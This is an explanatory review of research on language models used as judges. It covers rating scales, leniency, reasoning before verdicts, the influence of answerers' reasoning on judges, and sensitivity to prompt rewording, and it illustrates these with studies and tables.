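Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model mattered most. Switching models changed whether a judge rated too high or too low in 83% of comparisons, while changing only the scale did so in 40% for sentiment and 53% for toxicity. The size of the shifts supports this less clearly. On toxicity, changing the scale moved the bias by 0.19 points on average, more than the 0.15 from changing the model, but the average for scale drops to 0.07 if the −3 to 3 scale is excluded.

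No model was consistently best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on the 0–100 scale, so a judge chosen by testing on one scale can be the wrong choice for another. Averaging the scores of three different models, whatever prompt and scale each used, cut the bias by about 35% on toxicity and 37% on sentiment.

### Why the two studies favour different scales

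The results conflict less than they seem to, because 0–100 is the only scale both studies tested. It came a close second in the first study and roughly tied with 0–1 for first in the second. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test 0–5.

The studies also measured different things. The first used ICC to compare the average of six judges with the average of 12 people, on tasks that included summaries and long chatbot answers. The second looked mainly at the bias and average error of single judges rating short sentences. The first also allowed fractional scores on every scale, which removed the rounding advantage that finer scales had in the second.

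How the human labels were collected may matter most. In the first study, people scored every item on all three scales, so changing the range could affect their scores as well as the judges'. In the second, people used only the 1–7 scale, so judges using other scales were compared with converted labels. The first design suits a team that is about to collect human scores and can choose one scale for both people and judges, while the second suits a team that wants a judge to reproduce existing labels.

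Neither study gives a reason to prefer 0–5 everywhere. A sensible default is to give the judge the scale the raters used, let it answer with decimals or use weighted scores, and say in the prompt what the middle of the scale means. Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the two end scores worked about as well as describing all five, but the toxicity results show that the midpoint also needs a description when its everyday meaning is misleading. If a team has enough human labels to compare two scales on its own task, that comparison will be more informative than either study's average.

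### When grades become finer

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, grade students' short answers to science questions with a reference answer in the prompt. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five labels, it matched 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. It often confused "correct" with "partially correct" and gave partial credit to answers that people had marked irrelevant.

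The five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they are categories rather than a scale from bad to good. The drop therefore shows that finer distinctions are harder to reproduce, but it is weak evidence about whether 0–10 is worse than 0–5. A team that needs only a pass or fail could collect five-way verdicts, merge them into two groups and check whether these match human verdicts better than two-way verdicts collected directly. Deng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

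In one experiment, the judge left uncertain answers to people. It graded each answer ten times, and its verdict counted only if enough of the runs agreed. With two labels, tightening this requirement raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share of answers the judge graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. With five labels, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the judge then graded only 54% of the answers. The five-label scale therefore left many more answers to people, and the judge was still less accurate on the rest.

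### Leniency in a correct-or-incorrect task

Judges still differ in strictness when they have only two labels to choose from. In the second part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the verified answer in the prompt. They again used three levels of prompt detail, and this time ran each model at low and medium reasoning effort, which gave 60 versions of the judge.

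Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt, at 96.6% with the base prompt and 96.0% with the long one. Leniency, which the paper defines as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to either measure. Leniency varied widely between models, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. An older Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured work that resembled its own.

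False passes made up a smaller share of errors under the long prompt, both because there were fewer of them and because there were more false failures. Based on the reported error counts, false passes fell from about 330 to 249 in 12,000 verdicts, while false failures rose from about 76 to 226. The long prompt told judges to fail an answer for any critical error, even if its final result looked plausible, so it set a stricter standard as well as giving more detailed instructions.

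The labels complicate this further because most of them came from the 60 versions themselves. If at least 90% of the versions agreed on an answer, their majority verdict became the correct label. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and the researchers decided the other 47 by hand. The table separates the two groups, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of the label | Prompt | False passes | False failures |
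|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' majority (553 answers) | Base | 33 | 14 |
| | Long | 20 | 139 |
| Decided by hand (47 answers) | Base | 297 | 62 |
| | Long | 229 | 87 |

In the first group, a "false failure" means only that one version of the judge disagreed with nearly all the others. Some of those 139 verdicts may be right, if the long prompt led a judge to detect flawed reasoning that the rest had passed. The overall accuracy of 96.5% also reflects agreement among the judges more than agreement with people. On the 47 answers for which people decided the correct verdict, the judges were right only 64.4% of the time, and the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%.

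## Should the judge reason before giving its verdict?

Many judge prompts ask for reasons as well as a verdict, in the hope that giving reasons will make the judge grade more carefully. Whether it does depends partly on which the judge writes first. The table shows four arrangements for a judge that scores a reply from 1 to 5.

| Arrangement | What the judge writes | Can the reasons affect the score? |
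|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | "4" | There are none |
| Verdict, then explanation | "4. The reply is clear but omits the date." | No |
| Written reasoning, then verdict | "The reply is clear but omits the date. 4" | Yes |
| Model trained to reason | A long draft, often hidden from the user, and then any of the above | Yes, if they are in the draft |

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the text so far. If the judge gives its score first, the explanation that follows cannot affect the score. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of probability-weighted scores that the explanation also fits whichever score came out. A judge that gave similar probabilities to 3 and 4 and happened to write 3 would go on to justify a 3.

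Asking the judge for an explanation can change its score even when the explanation itself cannot, because the request is part of the prompt.

### Early tests

*G-EVAL* (2023), which introduced many researchers to weighted scores, used "chain-of-thought" in an unusual sense. The model wrote a list of evaluation steps based on the task description and criteria. Every later prompt included the same list, and the judge returned only a number. The steps were closer to an addition to the rubric than to reasoning about a particular text.

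Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested generated evaluation steps with GPT-3.5. On news summaries, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings for three of four criteria (from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence) and lowered it for fluency (from 0.361 to 0.319). On chatbot replies, they made little difference to three criteria and lowered agreement on the fourth. The steps often only paraphrased the criteria.

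Chiang and Lee then removed the steps and varied how the prompt asked for the score. They averaged 20 responses per summary and report these correlations with human ratings:

| What the prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| An answer in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
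| An analysis, then a score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking the judge for an explanation raised its agreement with human raters even when the explanation came after the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its score gives one that is easier to justify. A simpler cause may be the wording of the prompt, because agreement also rose on three of the four criteria when the model could answer in any form, even though it mostly still wrote just a number.

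Whether the judge writes its reasons or its score first can also shift the average score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave the same dialogues an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. The study did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear which average is closer to what human raters would give, but a team that changes the order should recheck its pass mark.

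### How reasoning can discard useful uncertainty

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of written reasoning with ordinary judges. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, all from 2024. The test sets were 2,985 answer pairs from RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges scored each answer separately, scored both answers in one prompt, or chose the better one. They used each format both with and without writing a brief explanation before the verdict.

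Judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons across the two scoring formats when their scores were weighted by probability. These weighted scores were usually more accurate than the single most likely score. The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench, with all figures based on the judges' probabilities.

| Judge | Separate scores: with reasoning | Without | Choosing one: with reasoning | Without |
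|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the three small judges when they scored answers separately and raised it when they chose between two answers. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning in both formats here, but slightly better with reasoning on MT-Bench (83.6% against 83.2% when scoring, and 87.3% against 85.9% when choosing). Prometheus is a special case because it was trained to write feedback before every verdict.

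Reasoning can reduce a scoring judge's agreement with human raters. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers, and a judge scores both from 1 to 5.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no reasoning | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.30 |
| Second answer, no reasoning | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.90 |
| First answer, after reasoning | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
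| Second answer, after reasoning | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 4.02 |

Suppose that, without reasoning, a judge's most likely score is 4 for each of two answers, but its probabilities for 3 and 5 favour the first. If it reasons before scoring, it might write that the first answer is "accurate but a little short" and the second is "clear, with one vague point". Either comment fits a score of 4 much better than any other, so nearly all the probability moves to 4. Each score now depends on the one line of reasoning the judge wrote, and the probability-weighted scores no longer separate the answers.

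The measured probabilities show this narrowing. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for a RewardBench answer averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The narrowing also explains why removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for weighted scores but only 1.4 for the most likely score, which ignores the spread.

The judges in this study wrote one explanation per item, always choosing the most likely next word. Several runs with some randomness would follow different lines of reasoning, and averaging their scores would recover some of the lost spread. In the example, if 40% of the runs gave the first answer a 5, 50% a 4 and 10% a 3, the average would be 4.30 again. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 responses, which may partly explain why writing an analysis before the score did so well in their test. Yamauchi and colleagues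 averaged five and found that reasoning added almost nothing once the prompt contained criteria. Wang and colleagues did not test averaging, so their result is a warning only about using a single reasoned score.

### Reasons first or score first, against expert labels

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of explanation and score on 700 real chatbot conversations that experts had scored from 1 to 5. Two nearly identical prompts told the judge to sum up the evidence in one sentence and then decide on a score, but one had it print the sentence first and the other the score first. A third prompt asked for the score alone. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with the experts for each prompt.

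| Judge | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

Writing the reason first gave the lowest agreement for all three judges, although most of the gaps for the two Qwen3 models are small. Qwen2.5-14B's agreement dropped sharply, but its correlation with the experts fell much less, from 0.582 with the score alone to 0.476 with the reason first. Much of the drop in agreement therefore came from changes in the level or spread of its scores rather than their order.

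Qwen3-Max's best result came from the prompt that put the reason after the score, too late to improve it. The table therefore does not support the conclusion Sun and colleagues draw from that result, that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. The request for a reason may still have helped, as it seems to have done in 2023. The test also covers only one-sentence reasons, which leave little room for checking anything.

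### Models trained to reason

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers, and its training rewards reasoning that leads to correct solutions. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, which can run with this "thinking" on or off. The models chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and the computation used relative to the plain prompt.

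| Prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Plain, thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Rubric, no thinking | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Reference answer, no thinking | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Seven graded examples, no thinking | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2 to 9.0 |

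Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, while adding seven examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 and took several times as much computation. For all three models, the gap between judging with and without thinking was wider in the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, than in Chat Hard, where the worse answer is deceptive, although the paper describes Chat Hard as having the widest gap. Even with thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% accuracy on Chat Hard and Safety.

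Safety is the exception, where a rubric helped more than thinking. This is probably because the verdict depends on a policy about what a good refusal looks like, and the judge can't work out that policy by thinking if the prompt leaves it out.

The computation figures include reading the prompt, so the increase from reasoning looks small. Waiting time depends more on how much the judge writes, so reasoning may increase it by a larger proportion.

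Thinking also made the 4B model's verdicts more stable. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the share of unchanged verdicts rose from 83% without thinking to 91% with it. The share rose from 87% to 92% when they added a false claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 74% to 83% when a model padded the worse answer with extra words. These figures don't measure agreement with people.

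This study uses the benchmark's own preference labels. In mathematics and code, one answer is usually right and the other wrong, so the large gains there show that thinking helps a judge find errors. They are weaker evidence that thinking brings a judge closer to human opinion.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of the same kind. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, while judgments on safety and knowledge questions improved little or got worse. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning included irrelevant considerations. The thinking and non-thinking modes also disagreed less in larger models. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router that selects which items to send to the thinking mode within a fixed budget.

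These results conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than the titles suggest. The Qwen models chose between two answers, and reasoning also helped the small judges in the earlier study when they used that format. The Qwen models could also write enough to work through a problem, whereas a judge writing a brief explanation may only state its conclusion. On the mathematics and code pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with separate weighted scores fell from 81.9% to 70.2% when it wrote a brief explanation first.

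### Reasoning judges against human ratings

Results are more mixed when judges are compared with human raters. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita et al., 2025) compared early reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. On one set of news summaries, DeepSeek-V3 had an average Kendall's tau of 0.399 with human ratings, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, had 0.351. R1 was much better at judging whether a summary is consistent with its article (0.565 against 0.331) but worse on coherence, relevance and fluency. Two of the three smaller reasoning models in the study did worse than their counterparts even on consistency, so R1's results don't establish that reasoning generally helps with checkable criteria and hurts on more impressionistic ones.

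Reasoning effort mattered for some tasks but not others. OpenAI's o3-mini judged summaries equally well at low, medium and high effort. On translations from English to German, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high.

Longer reasoning is not always better. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* that reasoning models spent too much thought on easy translations. The human experts had marked each error, rated its severity and deducted points, typically five for a major error and one for a minor one. Zhan and colleagues trained models on short synthetic examples of this procedure. The models' reasoning became about 35 times shorter, and a 7-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts rose by 8.7 points. The training also taught the models the scoring rules, so the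 gain does not show that shorter reasoning alone would help.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, provides the best recent evidence. The judge reads a log that can contain hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it identifies the subgoal the agent was pursuing and decides whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether the step completed the subgoal. People had labelled the same steps. The judges were three versions of GPT-5.6, from the large Sol to the small Luna, at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores below are F1 averaged over the "yes" and "no" labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

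| Reasoning effort | Sol, all four labels | Terra, all four | Luna, all four | Sol, completed | Sol, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| Low | 78.4 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 86.8 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| High | 81.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 65.8 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 79.3 | 74.5 | 93.8 | 65.3 |
| Maximum | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 94.3 | 61.9 |
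| Second human | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 91.6 |

More reasoning generally made the judges agree more with human raters, and almost all of Sol's gain came from recognising when a subgoal was complete. A little reasoning was sometimes worse than none, and Terra beat its score without reasoning only at extra-high effort.

Sol's feasibility judgments moved away from the human labels as it reasoned more. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Perhaps a judge that reasons for longer is more likely to think of a way the step could have worked. The feasibility scores cover only steps where the judge identified the right subgoal, so the settings are not compared on exactly the same steps, but Sol identified the subgoal well at every setting.

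Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reasoning effort had no effect when judges marked exam answers against a verified solution. This makes sense because comparing an answer with a solution takes little reasoning, while following an agent through hundreds of screenshots takes a lot. A team can expect reasoning to help when the judge has to trace or calculate something that the prompt does not supply. When the verdict depends on taste or an unstated standard, a clearer rubric is a better first step.

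Consistency between runs is a poor basis for deciding whether a judge should reason first, because written reasoning can make a judge more consistent by narrowing its scores, whether or not they match people's. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made weaker judges much less consistent on hard items, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or became slightly more consistent. The study measured only consistency, so it doesn't show whether explanations improve agreement with human raters.

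### When the judge reads the answerer's reasoning

The models under evaluation often reason before they answer too, and a judge prompt can include that reasoning with the final answer. This gives the judge more to check, but persuasive reasoning can also lead it to accept a wrong answer.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers to 500 factual questions, first without the answerer's reasoning and then with it. Another model labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the dataset's correct answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted as correct, calculated from the published results.

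| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers: answer only | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers: answer only | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weak judges, while two of the three strong ones used it to catch more errors. One question was about the identity of the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B puts the song on the wrong album, invents a fan with a connection to the band, and gives the wrong name. Each step follows from the last, so a judge that does not know the facts does not detect the errors.

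DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five times as many of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Even where reading the reasoning helped Claude, it also led Claude to reject too many correct answers, including 44% of Qwen3-8B's, compared with 9% without the reasoning.

On easy tasks, this leniency can look like an improvement. About 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of school mathematics problems were correct, so a judge that passed nearly every answer after reading the reasoning agreed with the labels more often than it had without the reasoning. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 80% to 56%.

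Tu and colleagues also added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. Adding the same sentences at the end had a much smaller effect. The judges were evidently responding to how well the reasoning flowed, even though their instructions were to judge only whether the answer was correct.

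The experiment's prompt told judges to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so some rejections may only mean the judge was unsure. The judges also had to reply without reasoning of their own, and a judge that works out the answer first might be harder to persuade. Until someone tests that, a judge that only has to decide whether the final answer is correct should not see the answerer's reasoning.

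## How much do verdicts and human agreement change when the instruction is only reworded?

"Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" mean the same thing, so a judge should give the same verdict for both. If it doesn't, its verdicts are unstable, but its agreement with human labels may not change.

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items under two wordings of an instruction, and matches the human labels on 800 items each time. If 120 of the 200 errors under each wording are on the same items, each wording also has 80 errors of its own. The verdicts differ on those 160 items because only one wording produces the right answer. They are the same on the 120 shared errors because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Rewording the instruction therefore changes the verdict on 16% of items, while agreement with the human labels stays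 at 80%.

Two wordings that each agree with human labels on 80% of items could give the same verdict on every item, if they share every error, or different verdicts on 40% of items, if they share none. But if two wordings disagree on 16% of items, their agreement with human labels can differ by at most 16 percentage points.

### Allowing for ordinary variation between runs

Judges also change some verdicts when the prompt stays the same. Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each pair of answers, and on average 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's majority verdict. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, cut this share to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

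Yagubyan then tried a second wording on ten questions, with 20 runs per wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. That is a high rate, but the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so a nearly even vote could have changed by chance. The second wording also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. The study had no human labels for these items, so it can't show whether either wording was better.

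To isolate the effect of rewording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, subtract repeat agreement from agreement across wordings:

Δ = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

Suppose a judge answers "yes" to an item 90% of the time under one wording and 60% of the time under another. Two runs with different wordings give the same verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability 0.82, and two with the second agree with probability 0.52, which averages 0.67. The difference is −0.09, a loss of 0.09. In general, the expected difference for an item is

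Δ = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings. This is negative unless the wordings produce exactly the same probabilities, so a loss that is merely different from zero is not much of a finding. The size of the loss is what matters.

Because the formula squares the differences, it can understate the effect of rewording when a judge's verdicts vary randomly. If a perfectly repeatable judge changes its verdict on 30% of items, the loss is 0.30. If a noisy judge's probability of a "yes" verdict shifts by 0.30 on every item, the average change is the same, but the loss is only 0.09.

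### What rewording cost 25 judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no OpenAI models. Their 880 items came from existing datasets with human labels. They wrote five wordings of the instruction for each of four tasks, paired each item with two of them, and ran each pairing twice. All but one judge ran at temperature zero.

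| Task | Verdict | Items | Average loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Score from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 250 | 0.057 |
| Which response is better | A or B | 130 | 0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 250 | 0.034 |

A loss of 0.181 means that rewording changed about 18 more verdicts per 100 than running the same prompt again did.

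The researchers treated a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. All four averages are larger than that, but models from one company share much of their training, so the judges are not independent evidence. Seven of the 25 came from Alibaba. When the researchers grouped judges by company, only the losses for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the threshold, though the loss for preference came close to doing so. They also chose the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and only the loss for coherence would have passed a threshold of 0.05.

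Coherence lost the most, partly because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its verdict. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, not far above the loss for factuality. Most changes on the full scale were of one point. A team that only checks whether a summary scores at least 4 would therefore see far fewer changes than a team that reports the score itself.

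The judges also matched human labels least well on coherence. The best judge gave the exact human score to 45.2% of summaries, while always answering "4" would have matched 34.8%. Stability varied widely between judges, with losses on coherence ranging from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently more stable.

One test shows why the loss can be misleading by itself. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent harness, a program that sent the model the same items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature.

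| Claude Haiku 4.5, coherence | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Agent harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |

The loss is smaller in the harness even though the judge is less stable there by both measures. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for the 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task whose repeat agreement was below 0.90. Including them would lower the average loss for coherence to 0.158 and raise the loss for relevance slightly, to 0.039.

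The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. That version's 75 items were written into the program's code, although the paper described them as coming from benchmarks. In every pair the correct answer came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One of the factuality wordings asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes" and made consistent judges look inconsistent.

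The new version fixes these faults, but nobody independent has checked that its wordings are equivalent. A program confirmed only that both wordings in each pair allow the same answers and don't reverse the question. The researchers print all 20 wordings, and the five for coherence seem nearly interchangeable. All five ask for a number from 1 to 5 and describe 1 as "incoherent" and 5 as "very coherent", so a difference in meaning probably doesn't explain the largest loss.

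### Is the scoring to blame?

In other research on language models, some apparent sensitivity to wording came from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, put the questions from six benchmarks to seven models in 12 wordings. They compared rigid scoring methods with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked each answer against the correct one.

On a set of school science questions, the rigid method used only the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. Gemma 2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with about half a point under the judge. Rankings of four models were also more consistent across wordings with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 rather than 0.30. In mathematics, where the scoring program could recognise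 different ways of writing the same answer, rankings were equally consistent with either method.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring methods that fail to recognise correct answers. People who marked a sample of the answers also found some real sensitivity, since the wording changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of questions.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this research tests ways of scoring a model, whereas their own tests the scorer. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions put to the models, not the judge's instruction. Replacing a rigid scorer with a judge may well make a benchmark more stable, but that doesn't show how much the judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt. Hua and colleagues also gave the judge the correct answer, which made its task unusually easy.

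The reply is sound, but the objection still applies to part of the JudgeSense data, because the researchers count any answer their program cannot read as a disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33% of relevance prompts in one set of wordings and 12% in the other, so much of its apparent sensitivity on that task was a formatting problem. The researchers leave this result out of their average. Sonnet also refused about a quarter of these prompts, which concerned COVID-19. On coherence, however, no judge gave unreadable answers more than 0.8% of the time, so rigid scoring cannot explain the loss there.

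### Do people change their answers too?

If human raters also respond to changes in wording, it would be unfair to expect perfect stability from a judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by giving people and judges the same reworded instructions. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They graded dialogues, summaries and answers to questions from 12 datasets. Each task had an original prompt and four rewordings by Claude 3 Opus.

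The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. Kappa was 0.89 when they ran the same prompt five times on 100 items per judge, and 0.80 for ten human annotators who rated 650 items between them using the reworded instructions. The judges' kappa across the five wordings was much lower than both figures.

The size of the drop is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. Its text describes a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, but the average in its main table is 0.40, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both 0.24 and 0.40 are far below the repeat baseline, so the judges were clearly sensitive to the changes in the prompts.

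Some of those changes went beyond wording. The table compares four tasks, using the judges' average kappa and the prompts that the researchers published.

| Task | Kappa across wordings | How the prompts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported by the evidence? | 0.69 | The same rule in different words |
| Is the answer correct? | 0.47 | The same rules, with longer or shorter descriptions of the scores |
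| Does the answer convey the same information as the reference? | 0.39 | Some describe all five scores, others only 1 and 5 |
| How good is the answer overall? | 0.28 | Different lists of qualities |

Among the prompts for rating overall quality, one mentions accuracy, depth and creativity, another coherence and informativeness, and a third clarity and usefulness. A careful person might reasonably give different scores under these instructions. Some of the prompts for rating summaries include a reference summary and others do not. Three annotators scored whether pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which suggests that they noticed some differences too.

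Kappa may also exaggerate the instability on yes-or-no questions. The original prompt matched the majority verdict of the five prompts on 94.7% of these items, yet kappa was only about 0.21. Kappa is lower when one answer is much more common than the other, as "yes" probably is when the question is whether a reply is understandable.

The human baseline of 0.80 is uncertain, because Krippendorff's alpha, which is usually close to Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.63 for the same annotators. The prompts that the paper labels as part of the human study also cover only one task, comparing an answer with a reference. The judges' kappa on that task was 0.39, which is a fairer comparison with the human figure than an average over all tasks. The gap is still large, especially since the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

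Subasic and colleagues suggest that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is weak because they measured how well GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-4o on various tasks, not how consistent GPT-5.1's verdicts are when the wording changes. The JudgeSense results are better evidence about recent judges.

### How far agreement with people moves

Although many of the judges' individual scores changed, their overall agreement with human ratings barely did. In the three datasets for which Subasic and colleagues had human ratings, the correlation with those ratings was 0.42 for the original prompt and 0.44 for the best of the five prompts on one dataset, 0.47 and 0.49 on another, and 0.49 for both on the third. These gaps were too small for the researchers to tell which of the five prompts was best.

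*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that rewording had mostly small effects with more recent judges. Eight judges scored how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. The scoring rubric stayed the same, but the request around it had three wordings at each of five levels of politeness, from rude to very deferential. The table shows weighted kappa with human labels for the neutral wordings, and the change at the rudest and most deferential levels.

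| Judge | Neutral | Rude | Very deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |

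For six of the eight judges, tone changed kappa by less than 0.025. The choice of judge mattered much more, since kappa with the neutral wordings ranged from 0.327 to 0.497 across judges.

DeepSeek agreed better with people when the request was rude or very deferential, apparently because both made it stricter. With the neutral wordings, its average score was 0.54 points higher than the human average. Stricter scoring brought it closer to the human raters but did not necessarily make it better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. If the raters had been more lenient, the same change could have lowered agreement. Longer and more detailed prompts can also change how lenient a judge is.

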